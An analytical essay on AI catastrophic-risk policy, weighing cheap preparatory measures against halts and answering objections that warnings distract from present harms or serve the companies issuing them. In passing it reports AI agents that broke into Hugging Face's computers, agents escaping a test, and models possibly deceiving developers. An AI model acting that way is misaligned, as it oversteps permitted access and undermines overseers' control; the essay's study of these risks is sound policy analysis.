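### Measures that do well on every credible view

A government may prefer measures that it won't regret whether the danger turns out to be large or small. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose that governments avoid heavy restrictions for now but build up the information, legal powers and expert staff they would need to impose such restrictions quickly. Recruiting specialists and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that waits for proof of danger may be unable to respond. Regulating too early can also fail. In 1992 the United States passed a law on home audio recording, and personal computers soon made most of it obsolete.

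This preparation wastes a modest amount of public money if the sceptics are right, but it might save millions of lives if the danger is serious. It could also help the industry, since an unprepared government might react to a disaster with clumsy and excessive rules.

Winter and Bullock go too far when they add that governments should be willing to spend almost unlimited sums on it. They reason that even a 5% chance of some benefit would justify the cost a thousand times over, but a government that reasoned this way about every important technology would soon run out of money. Their approach of preparing to act is also not enough if, as one credible view holds, a catastrophe is likely within a few years. They concede that governments may eventually have to do more.

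### Which duties survive at low probabilities

The table illustrates how the necessary probability depends on the measure. Its costs and effects are invented, but each life is again worth $13 million and only Americans count. The five-year halt costs $2 trillion a year in lost output and delays medicine that would have saved one in ten of the roughly 3 million Americans who die each year. Over the five years, these losses come to $29.5 trillion.

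| Measure | Cost to the United States | Share of the extinction risk it removes | Risk at which it begins to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and an emergency channel | $1 billion | 1% | 0.002% |
| Inspecting and testing models | $10 billion | 5% | 0.005% |
| Safety research | $100 billion | 5% | 0.05% |
| Five-year halt that rivals join | $29.5 trillion | 25% | 2.7% |
| Five-year halt that rivals ignore | $29.5 trillion | 10% | 6.7% |

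On these figures, reporting and inspection are worthwhile even if the risk is only 0.01%. At the researchers' median estimate of 5%, the United States should join a halt that its rivals also join but should not halt alone. Cooperation therefore lowers the probability at which a drastic measure makes sense. If a halt in one country merely handed the lead to more reckless developers, no probability of catastrophe would justify it.

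States therefore already have a duty to take the cheaper measures, which all three rules support: monitoring frontier developers, requiring them to report incidents, funding safety research and keeping emergency channels open. Each would also help against smaller disasters, such as an attack on hospital computers, so the case for them doesn't depend only on the risk of extinction. Monitoring and research are also useful when experts disagree, because they can show whether the danger is real, as further measurements did for the 2025 asteroid.

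To justify halting frontier development, states would need a much higher probability of catastrophe, good evidence that a halt would reduce the danger, and some assurance that rivals would stop too. The prohibition in the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, published by the Future of Life Institute, would need an even stronger justification, because governments would lift it only once there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence was safe and strong public support for building it. That could take decades, and the lost benefits would grow each year. Someone who shares Yampolskiy's view of the danger can accept those losses, but a government that puts the risk at 1% would struggle to justify them to citizens waiting for a cure that AI might help find.

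Limits on the pace of development fall between incident reporting and a halt. A 60-day wait before a company uses a new model to build the next one is far less burdensome than a halt, so a lower probability of catastrophe is enough to justify it. That probability must still be higher than the one needed to justify incident reporting.

These thresholds should be lower for states whose companies create the danger. People generally need a stronger justification for exposing others to a risk than for failing to protect them from it. A probability too low to oblige Kenya to spend much on preventing an AI catastrophe might still oblige the United States or China to restrain its developers.

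## The objection that warnings draw attention from present harms

Even a worthwhile measure can be a mistake if it keeps a government from doing something more urgent. Critics who make the distraction argument fear that governments will neglect the harms AI already causes while they prepare for a disaster that may never come. A widely used American health algorithm, for example, referred Black patients for extra care less often than white patients who were just as ill, and mistakes in facial recognition have led police to arrest innocent people.

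### A claim about what would otherwise have happened

The argument has four premises.

1. Governments, funders and newspapers have limited time, money and attention for AI.
2. Warnings of catastrophe take up a share of these.
3. Without the warnings, that share would go to present harms.
4. Present harms are certain, and they fall mostly on people with little power to protect themselves.

Therefore the warnings leave vulnerable people with less protection from harm that is already happening.

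Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, wrote in 2023 that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Swoboda and colleagues quote Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, as saying that dwelling on existential threats "only takes the focus away" from what is important now. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call the worry one of "deferred justice", in which people harmed by biased AI must wait until someone has dealt with speculative risks. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, add that fear of catastrophe not only distracts from work on real harms but also paralyses it.

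Some people who warn of catastrophe treat present harms as secondary. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he answered that once everyone is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter" (Silva, 2026, *Whose Safety?*). That would be a conclusive reason to treat present harms as secondary only if extinction were certain and close. If the chance of extinction is 5%, there is a 95% chance that people will go on living with biased and intrusive AI.

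The first two premises are hard to deny, and researchers have documented many of the harms in the fourth. The third is a factual claim about what would have happened without the warnings. Suppose a parliamentary committee holds four hearings a year on AI, all about discrimination and fraud, and then decides because of the warnings to spend three on catastrophe. If it still has time for only four, present harms get one. But if its members now think AI deserves ten, present harms get seven, and the extra time comes from some other subject, such as fisheries.

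### An experiment with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether the warnings distract ordinary people. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their hypotheses in advance so they could not fit them to the results.

The participants were in four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone.

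Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average ratings. The number in brackets is the P-value, adjusted for testing many hypotheses. It is roughly the probability that chance alone would produce an effect at least this large. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

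| Rating and scale | Study 1, February 2024 (3,000 in the US) | Study 2, May 2024 (1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK) | Study 3, June 2024 (4,800 in the US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of causing existential harm, 1–5 | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| Capability of causing existential harm, 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| Capability of causing immediate harm, 1–5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
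| Capability of causing immediate harm, 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1–10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1–10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing existential harm. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen, but most rose slightly or barely changed. In Study 3, participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

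One result does suggest distraction. In Study 2, people who had read the existential headlines expected immediate harms to have less impact, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after the correction. On the same question, Study 3 had more participants and showed a small rise that could easily be due to chance. Its figures imply that the true effect is probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a fall as large as Study 2's is unlikely among Americans. But Study 3 did not repeat Study 2 exactly, because it had no British participants and each person rated every statement instead of one of each kind.

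The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people care less about bias or job losses. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of years of such headlines. They also did not measure what legislatures, funders or newsrooms do. Participants could rate both dangers as very worrying, but an editor has only one front page, a foundation has a limited budget, and a minister equally concerned about both may have time for only one bill.

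Narayanan, who had once accepted the distraction argument, said when the results came out that he had been wrong. He thought events had supported neither its claim about individual opinions nor its claim about the campaign groups that influence policy. In his view, campaigners on present harms and campaigners on catastrophe have often benefited from each other's efforts since 2023, though they are generally unwilling to work together.

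### Summits, laws and grants

The objection is strongest when applied to international summits. Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) reviewed 167 papers on large AI models in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* and found 14 categories of risk and harm, from discrimination to environmental damage. They complain of a "visibility gap" between these real-world consequences and the speculative disasters that dominated the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the G7's talks on AI, known as the Hiroshima process. Of Bletchley's four round tables on risk, three dealt with subjects related to existential risk and one with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers had said beforehand that they did not mean to play down bias or job losses, which they thought other international talks and national governments could handle better.

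Subjects do seem to compete for space at summits, but catastrophic risk has not kept the advantage it had in 2023. Later summits in Paris and New Delhi gave it less attention. At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI in July 2026, several participants described the harms of AI's supply chain, from mining to data processing. Venturini and Meira consider the new attention to inequality and concentrated markets a key shift.

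Legislatures can cover more issues than a two-day meeting can. Swoboda and colleagues examine critics' claims that the warnings increase hype and investment, let executives dominate policy debates, help companies steer discussion towards the future, and lead politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. They ask whether each effect is real, whether the warnings caused it, and whether it distracts from present harms. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the increased alarm. As for politicians, President Biden's 2023 order covered bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as the most powerful models. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, partly because it overlooked the dangers of smaller models.

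Recent laws suggest that governments can deal with both present harms and catastrophic risks. In 2025 California adopted a law on frontier models and, within weeks, another that requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. The US Congress has passed no law on catastrophic risk from frontier AI, but a federal law enacted in May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes of people without their consent. The first parts of the EU's AI Act to take effect, in February 2025, banned practices such as social scoring and most emotion recognition at work.

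The strongest evidence for the distraction argument also comes from the EU, which is already enforcing its rules on the most capable models but has postponed those on uses such as hiring. People rejected by a biased hiring tool in the meantime will have less protection than the original law promised. But the European Commission proposed the delay because technical standards were not ready and companies had complained about the cost of complying, so pressure for lighter regulation is a more likely cause than warnings of extinction.

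Present harms also attract political attention in their own right. Luccioni and LaCroix report that opposition to data centers, which strain local power and water supplies, became one of the most bipartisan issues in the American midterm elections of November 2026. New York State, San Francisco and Thailand have all temporarily halted construction. The elections took place in the same autumn as Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, when warnings of catastrophe were more prominent than ever.

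The evidence on money is older and weaker. In August 2023, a few months after the Statement on AI Risk, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, up from $570,000 over five years in 2021. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms. After the warnings of spring 2023, Google searches for AI ethics and algorithmic bias were also more common than before, and well-known critics such as Meredith Whittaker and Emily Bender gained Twitter followers faster. When searches for existential risk rose, searches for copyright fell slightly, even after adjustment for general interest in AI, while searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by about the same amount. But interest in everything about AI was growing that year. Foundations can also take months to decide on a grant, so the warnings may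 have affected funding only later.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they concede that the warnings could cause some distraction. Their conclusion is fair, but it does not disprove premise 3. Attention to present harms has grown, but nobody can observe how fast it would have grown without the warnings.

### Where researchers put their effort

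Research offers a better test because papers can be counted. Silva used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, overtaking ethics papers, which cover harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 over the same period.

The distraction argument seems to predict this, but ethics papers also grew as a share of all papers, from 4.6% to 6.0%, although their share fell to 4.2% at the general conferences on machine learning and language. Safety and ethics together grew from about 5% of all papers to more than 12%, so safety grew mainly at the expense of other AI research. Little of the growth was about catastrophe, since only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about keeping control of AI, deception by models, dangerous capabilities or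 biological risks. Most safety papers were about how models work inside, how attackers get around their safeguards, or how to train them to behave as intended, all of which can also help with present harms.

Silva's more troubling finding is that only 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. No safety paper names Black communities. Silva's definitions explain part of the gap, because they count most research on social bias in language models as ethics. But one branch of safety research includes tests for biased output, and none of its 91 papers treats race as a substantial topic.

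Frontier developers' published safety policies have a similar gap. They set thresholds for help with weapons, hacking and loss of control, but most set none for discrimination. NVIDIA's policy, one of two exceptions, sends cases of large-scale unlawful discrimination to an ethics committee. According to *Brainrot* (2026), companies nonetheless tend to give priority to discrimination, hate speech and harmful content because breaking the law can lead to fines or exclusion from a market. If so, people who want companies to take discrimination seriously have more to gain from well-enforced laws than from an end to warnings about catastrophe.

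### Catastrophes that build up

The distraction argument also assumes that present harms and catastrophic risks are separate problems. Kasirzadeh (*Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, 2024) disputes this by distinguishing two ways an existential catastrophe could happen. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, as when a superintelligence with the wrong goal seizes the world's resources. An accumulative catastrophe builds up from many smaller harms that weaken society until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

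Kasirzadeh illustrates the second kind with a story set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made it hard for people to agree on basic facts. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these problems is fatal by itself, but then an AI-driven attack shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash, riots follow, and governments cannot coordinate a response because people no longer trust them or each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

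One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become a global one. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads, but weaker evidence that the world could not recover, since most economies were growing again within two years. Kasirzadeh's scenario therefore works better as an example of a catastrophic risk than of an existential one, but a catastrophic risk is enough to support the argument for a shared duty.

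Another objection is that nobody could track so many small harms and predict how they will combine. Kasirzadeh regards this complexity as realistic and calls for a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share their findings, as financial regulators do to detect threats to the whole banking system. Decisive risks would instead need central control of the most advanced AI, much like the control of nuclear materials. A government that took both kinds of risk seriously would need both kinds of oversight, which would cost more but leave fewer gaps.

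Some experts think familiar harms could also become catastrophic. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, the average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 12.8% for false information. These figures, like the estimates of extinction, are personal judgements, but they suggest that many experts do not sharply separate the two kinds of danger.

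Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social harm could contribute to a collapse. A landlord's software that wrongly rejects one tenant in fifty probably doesn't make a catastrophe more likely. The tenants still have a claim to protection, and that claim should not depend on a link to catastrophe.

### Measures that serve both aims, and some that conflict

People who study present harms and people who study catastrophe mostly work separately. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined another set of 3,555 papers and found that more than 95% did not seriously engage with the tension between the fields, and only 32 rejected the other side's approach outright. Yet both fields work on auditing, more reliable tests and ways to understand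 a model's decisions. The examples in the table illustrate how one measure can serve both aims.

| Measure | Use against present harms | Use against catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Audits by outsiders | Find a hiring tool that rejects women unfairly | Find a model that can help someone make a virus |
| Incident reporting | Reveal a pattern of fraud or wrongful arrests | Reveal that agents have escaped from a test |
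| Methods for explaining a model's decisions | Show a customer why a bank refused a loan | Show developers whether a model is deceiving them |
| Stronger computer security | Keep thieves away from patients' records | Keep attackers from shutting down hospitals |

Even a measure that addresses both present harms and catastrophic risks does not remove all competition between them. An agency still has to decide whom to hire, and an inspector who can recognise a dangerous virus may know little about employment law. Swoboda and colleagues also give the example of removing biased and abusive text from a model's training data, which may reduce discrimination but do little to prevent a catastrophe. However, the resources at stake are often small. If the European Commission dissolved its 36-person unit for evaluating models, it could add only a few dozen people to the enforcement of anti-discrimination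 rules across 27 countries.

Safeguards can also harm the people they should protect. Silva cites studies of toxic-language filters and alignment training that found worse treatment of some racial groups, especially speakers of African American English. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend studying how safeguards from the two fields interact and who bears the harm when they clash. They cite a mathematical proof of one such clash, which shows that making a model both private and resistant to attack is harder than giving it either property alone.

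The sharpest conflict is over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A hospital in Nairobi can adapt such a model to Swahili without asking an American company, and researchers can examine it for bias. But a terrorist can remove its safeguards. If governments forbid such releases, they reduce the risk of misuse but give more power to the few companies that control the best models, a present harm critics already complain about. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see this as a disagreement about how much central control over AI is justified, and better testing alone won't settle it.

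Governments could still reduce the conflict by letting developers publish any model that gives no serious help with weapons or large-scale hacking, and restricting only the few that do. Hospitals and researchers would need guaranteed access to the restricted models at a fair price, because otherwise people in poorer countries would bear much of the burden of preventing misuse.

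## The objection that warnings serve those who issue them

Many of the loudest warnings about the dangers of AI come from people who sell it. Some critics conclude that these warnings are untrustworthy. Others think that catastrophe framing, which presents AI chiefly as a possible cause of global disaster, leads to bad policy even when the person giving the warning is honest.

### Fear as advertising

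Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, make the best-known argument about the motives behind the warnings. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they compare language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, toys that answer any question with a stock phrase, because the models produce fluent text without understanding it. They argue that corporate laboratories publish reports of machine "intelligence" that outsiders can't check, people who fear catastrophe cite those reports, and regulators turn their attention to imaginary disasters. According to Walters (2025), in *The ouroboros of hype*, their book *The AI Con* adds that "doomers" feed the hype by exaggerating the industry's importance and value.

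Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) suggests that such stories advertise AI better than anything companies could pay for. According to *The Psychology of AI Doom*, investors may reason that a technology able to destroy the world must be worth a lot, and a company can then present its own product as the safe one. Luccioni and LaCroix point out that the executives who issue these warnings also ask for huge amounts of capital, subsidised energy and looser environmental oversight so that they can build the technology faster.

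Part of this objection is out of date. In spring 2026 Bender was still describing AI companies' warnings as part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). But *"The AI Con" Con* objects that her and Hanna's description of AI would have fit the systems of 2020. They once complained, fairly, that nobody could test whether OpenAI's model solved problems absent from its training data, because OpenAI wouldn't describe the data. But when an AI system proves a theorem that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades, we can know the proof wasn't in the training data without seeing it. Companies may still exaggerate what their next model will do, but much of the power they advertise is real.

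If fear helps sell AI, we would expect the heads of the largest technology companies, which have the most AI to sell, to encourage that fear. The journalist Garrison Lovely examined this in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* and found that most of them play the danger down. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about AI matching people's general abilities, Jeff Bezos of Amazon called fears of an AI overlord overhyped, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. In 2014 Mark Zuckerberg reportedly invited Elon Musk to a meeting to get him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

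But a young company that needs money has different incentives from Microsoft, and Sam Altman's record fits the critics' account better. In February 2015 he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and by the end of the year he had co-founded OpenAI. In November 2023, with investors eager to fund the company, he said he didn't think people would go extinct. One reader of Lovely's article thought Altman had stoked fear to raise money and stopped once reassurance paid better. Lovely guesses that Altman believed what he said in 2015. An employee of a leading AI company who had discussed the subject privately with many of the people involved told Lovely that their concern was usually genuine.

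### Rules that only large firms can meet

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes, for its own benefit, the rules meant to restrain it. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $20 million a year. A company with revenue of $20 billion would barely notice, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million would have to close. In TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*, Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, said that people who warn of doom may be helping big companies this way without meaning to. In Schneier on Security's *AI Risks*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders made a similar point about the regulations Altman and Zuckerberg were calling for in 2023. Schneier had signed the Statement on AI Risk that spring, so a person can take the danger seriously and still distrust the remedies companies propose.

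But the companies have mostly lobbied against binding rules. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed the California bill on catastrophic risk that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have burdened the leading companies and spared most start-ups. Large American technology companies also asked the EU to exempt general-purpose AI from its strictest rules. The digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in four years, to $175 million in 2025, according to Chatham House. In the United States, a campaign fund aligned with OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has $125 million, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an online essay by a technology founder. This record better supports a different suspicion, that companies talk about danger in general while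 resisting the particular rules that would restrain them.

Anthropic's motives are harder to judge. It gave $20 million to a group that opposes that fund, and Dario Amodei wants a binding law. Sincere worry would explain this, but so would self-interest, since Anthropic is ahead and could probably afford to comply. Without settling that question, legislators can read the proposed law, see who would bear the cost, and exempt small developers whose models pose little danger.

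### How far to trust an interested witness

A roofer who says a roof leaks stands to profit from repairing it, but the roof may still leak. The homeowner should give the roofer's word less weight and look for a damp patch, or ask someone who doesn't repair roofs.

The table shows how much less weight a warning deserves when it comes from someone who stands to gain from it. It assumes a listener who at first sees a 10% chance that a danger is grave and then hears one warning. The first two columns of figures are invented, and the last is calculated from them by the ordinary rules of probability.

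| Who gives the warning | Chance of warning if the danger is grave | Chance of warning if it isn't | Listener's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who would warn in any case | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Someone who gains by warning | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| Someone with nothing at stake | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| Someone who loses by warning | 40% | 2% | 69% |

If a listener's belief in the danger starts at 10%, a warning from even the least trustworthy witness leaves it there. A critic who treats a company's warning as a sign of safety would have to show that companies warn more often when there is no danger. A sacrifice makes a warning more credible, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses did in 2026.

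Several prominent people who have warned about AI have no product to sell and don't need AI to look valuable. Geoffrey Hinton resigned from a senior post at Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the danger, according to *Can Humanity Survive AI*. Yoshua Bengio never joined a big technology company. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before any of his shares had vested. Senator Bernie Sanders, a longtime critic of billionaires, hosted a panel on AI's existential threat. *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026) presents the panel as part of his descent into "doomerism".

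Still, academics can gain attention and grants from alarm, and Schneier and Sanders note that the wealthy investor Jaan Tallinn co-founded the most prominent centres for studying AI safety. Outsiders also rely partly on companies' own reports about their models, so agreement among a hundred professors is weaker evidence if they have all read the same report. But reassurance should be treated with the same caution, because those who offer it also have interests at stake. Huang sells the chips, Tan backs start-ups that would prefer light regulation, and Yann LeCun, during his years at Meta, accused other companies of spreading fear to capture regulators.

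The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence that requires less trust in OpenAI's word, because the victim was another company. Luccioni and LaCroix object that talk of "rogue" agents made OpenAI's security failure look like a quirk of the technology, when ordinary rules on cybersecurity and product safety should apply. They are right that OpenAI is responsible, but others who could be harmed would also want to know that AI agents are capable of such a break-in.

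### Emergency powers

The objection about effects applies to honest warnings too. The political scientists Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver developed a theory of securitisation, in which someone with authority declares that a threat endangers the survival of a nation, or of something else people value. If the audience accepts this, the government can break rules it would normally have to follow, for example by acting in secret or ruling by decree. The theory doesn't depend on whether the threat is real. Buzan and Wæver generally preferred to handle threats through ordinary politics, where opponents can argue back.

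Human extinction is about the most serious danger anyone can warn of. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan call a measure extraordinary if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies instead of the criminals who misuse their products, or relies on emergency declarations and executive orders. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs.

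American history partly supports them. In the 1990s the government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteed access to private messages and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released his code. Courts and officials later lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act in less than seven weeks but didn't end the bulk collection of Americans' phone records until 2015. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore want supporters of strong AI controls to say how far they would go, such as whether they would ban open-weight models, require approval for every release, or restrict where researchers may travel.

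So far, warnings about AI have mostly led to ordinary legislation. The EU debated its AI Act for three years, California's legislature passed its law on frontier models in the usual way, and President Trump has rejected a slowdown. Governments would be most tempted to use emergency powers after a disaster, so legislators have a reason to limit those powers beforehand. For example, a law could let a regulator stop a training run for 30 days but require a judge's approval for anything longer. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves expect that governments that don't invest in resilience now will be forced to take extraordinary measures later.

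### Leaving AI to a few

Restricting access to powerful AI leaves it in a few hands. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan argues that many proposed defences against superintelligence would concentrate power in companies and governments and make society less resilient. He and Kapoor compare such restrictions to a dam. If a new method suddenly made powerful models cheap to train, the restrictions would fail, and the new abilities would reach everybody at once, in a society with little practice at defending itself.

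Narayanan and Kapoor think openness has worked better than restriction in computer security. Programs that find software flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more than attackers because they have better access to their own systems. The change was painful, and for a time fifteen-year-olds could bring down major websites, but nobody restricted access to computers. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that if AI turned out to be a normal technology, drastic controls would make things much worse, because they would probably increase problems such as inequality.

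However, the cost of building frontier AI already concentrates it. According to Chatham House, Altman has projected that one training run for a future model could cost $100 billion, and most safety rules cost very little by comparison. A ban on open-weight models would concentrate AI more than those rules would. The rule most likely to concentrate power is therefore a limit on who may use or share AI, and inspecting the largest developers doesn't require such a limit.

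Openness also helps defenders less against some threats. A company can send out a software fix within hours, but a new vaccine takes months to develop and distribute. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which governments should do whether or not they restrict models. Even they accept that testing models before release could give defenders useful time. Resilience against human attackers may also not be enough. The AI Futures Project disputes that people can stay safe by controlling AI systems they have not aligned with their own aims. If it is right, making such systems more widely available would add to the danger.

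### A threat that is also a prize

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb was possible and that Germany might be working on it. The United States went on to build the bomb, while Germany never came close. People who call AI decisive could likewise push a country to build what they warn about. Chatham House describes superintelligence as both a prize that the United States and China want and an existential risk for whichever of them loses the race. Opponents of a slowdown often use this argument. Eric Schmidt, who also warns about misuse, wants the United States to race China because a lead of even a few months could bring a "very, very profound advantage".

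At the lowest level of risk in the two-state game, a government that raced alone gained 15 from its lead and lost 10 from the added danger, a net gain of 5. If a warning doubles the government's estimate of the danger, racing alone becomes a net loss of 5 and is no longer tempting. But if the warning also convinces the government that the lead is worth twice as much, the net gain rises to 10, and racing alone is more attractive than before. The effect depends on whether officials conclude from the warning that nobody can control the technology or that whoever builds it first will be supreme.

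It is hard to tell how much warnings have contributed to the present race. OpenAI grew partly out of Altman's fears, and Amodei, probably the most worried of the leading executives, runs one of its main competitors. But companies also race because they expect to make money. Industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' spending on data centers and other equipment at $527 billion for 2026, and investors would hardly have paid for that out of fear alone. Governments have their own reasons to race too. Companies also have a reason to talk about China even if nobody mentions extinction, because, as Schneier and Sanders observe, a technology that seems critical to national defence can usually avoid regulation more easily.

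### Whether talk of extinction moves people

Warnings can also fail to persuade anyone to act, which matters in a democracy because legislators attend to what voters care about. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) give three psychological reasons to expect that talk of extinction will not mobilise the public. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate accelerating growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives.

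The researchers wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them in a survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each participant answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Messages about existential risk came last overall, last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

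This method ranks messages against one another, so it can't show that the extinction messages had no effect. Choosing a message in a survey is also easier than attending a meeting. In focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected their worry to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a British experiment that came closer to measuring action. In March 2026 the research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms and measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Extinction ranked last in both studies, but their results for job losses differed, which suggests that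 the best message depends on the country or on how researchers measure its effect.

People seem to behave similarly outside experiments. The campaign group PauseAI drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026, while a petition against one data center in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. But local protests don't easily become a movement. A Social Change Lab analysis in Waging Nonviolence (2025) describes resistance to AI as scattered and focused on particular harms, unlike the climate movement.

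The evidence that warnings numb people is weaker than the evidence that they fail to mobilise them. The essay reports that the share of people worried about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, citing the Seismic Foundation, a group that campaigns on AI risk. Yet Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work there, say that concern has held steady at about 60% in various polls. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate of existential risk among 89 attendees at the Harvard event rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. The attendees had chosen to come, and the researchers asked only about their beliefs, so the result shows that a long discussion can alarm interested newcomers, but not that they will act on their concern. The headlines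 in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did not numb their readers either.

The 1983 film *The Day After*, about a nuclear war, affected public opinion, which does not fit easily with the theory that people turn away from mass death. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers knew what had happened to Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War. If that explains the film's effect, people can face a catastrophe they can picture, which may also be why the messages about weapons did better than those about extinction.

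Politicians may respond differently from the public. ControlAI's team of three used warnings of extinction to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to support AI safety measures. Campaigners who start with jobs or water bills could attract far more people, but those people might stop campaigning once a company promised to retrain workers or recycle its water, and they would not necessarily support inspections of frontier models. A campaign against catastrophe therefore has to connect these harms to a measure that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, such as compulsory reporting of AI incidents.

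### A warning that would meet the criticisms

The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* advises people to start from shared values, speak plainly, stay grounded and be constructive. This should help with an audience that finds extinction too abstract, but a company could follow all of this advice and still be advertising. To answer criticism of its motives, a company would have to give outsiders evidence they can check and support rules that restrict it at least as much as its rivals. To avoid encouraging emergency powers or a race, it would have to ask for a limited measure and not present AI as a prize.

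A company might announce that its AI agents had broken into another firm's computers, and let independent investigators publish what they found in the records. It could then ask legislators for a law requiring every large developer, itself included, to report such incidents within three days. Courts could review the law, and it would expire after five years unless legislators renewed it. The company would also describe what a similar failure could do to a hospital, and say how confident it was that a worse one was possible. A reader could support this law without trusting the company or believing that AI might end human life.

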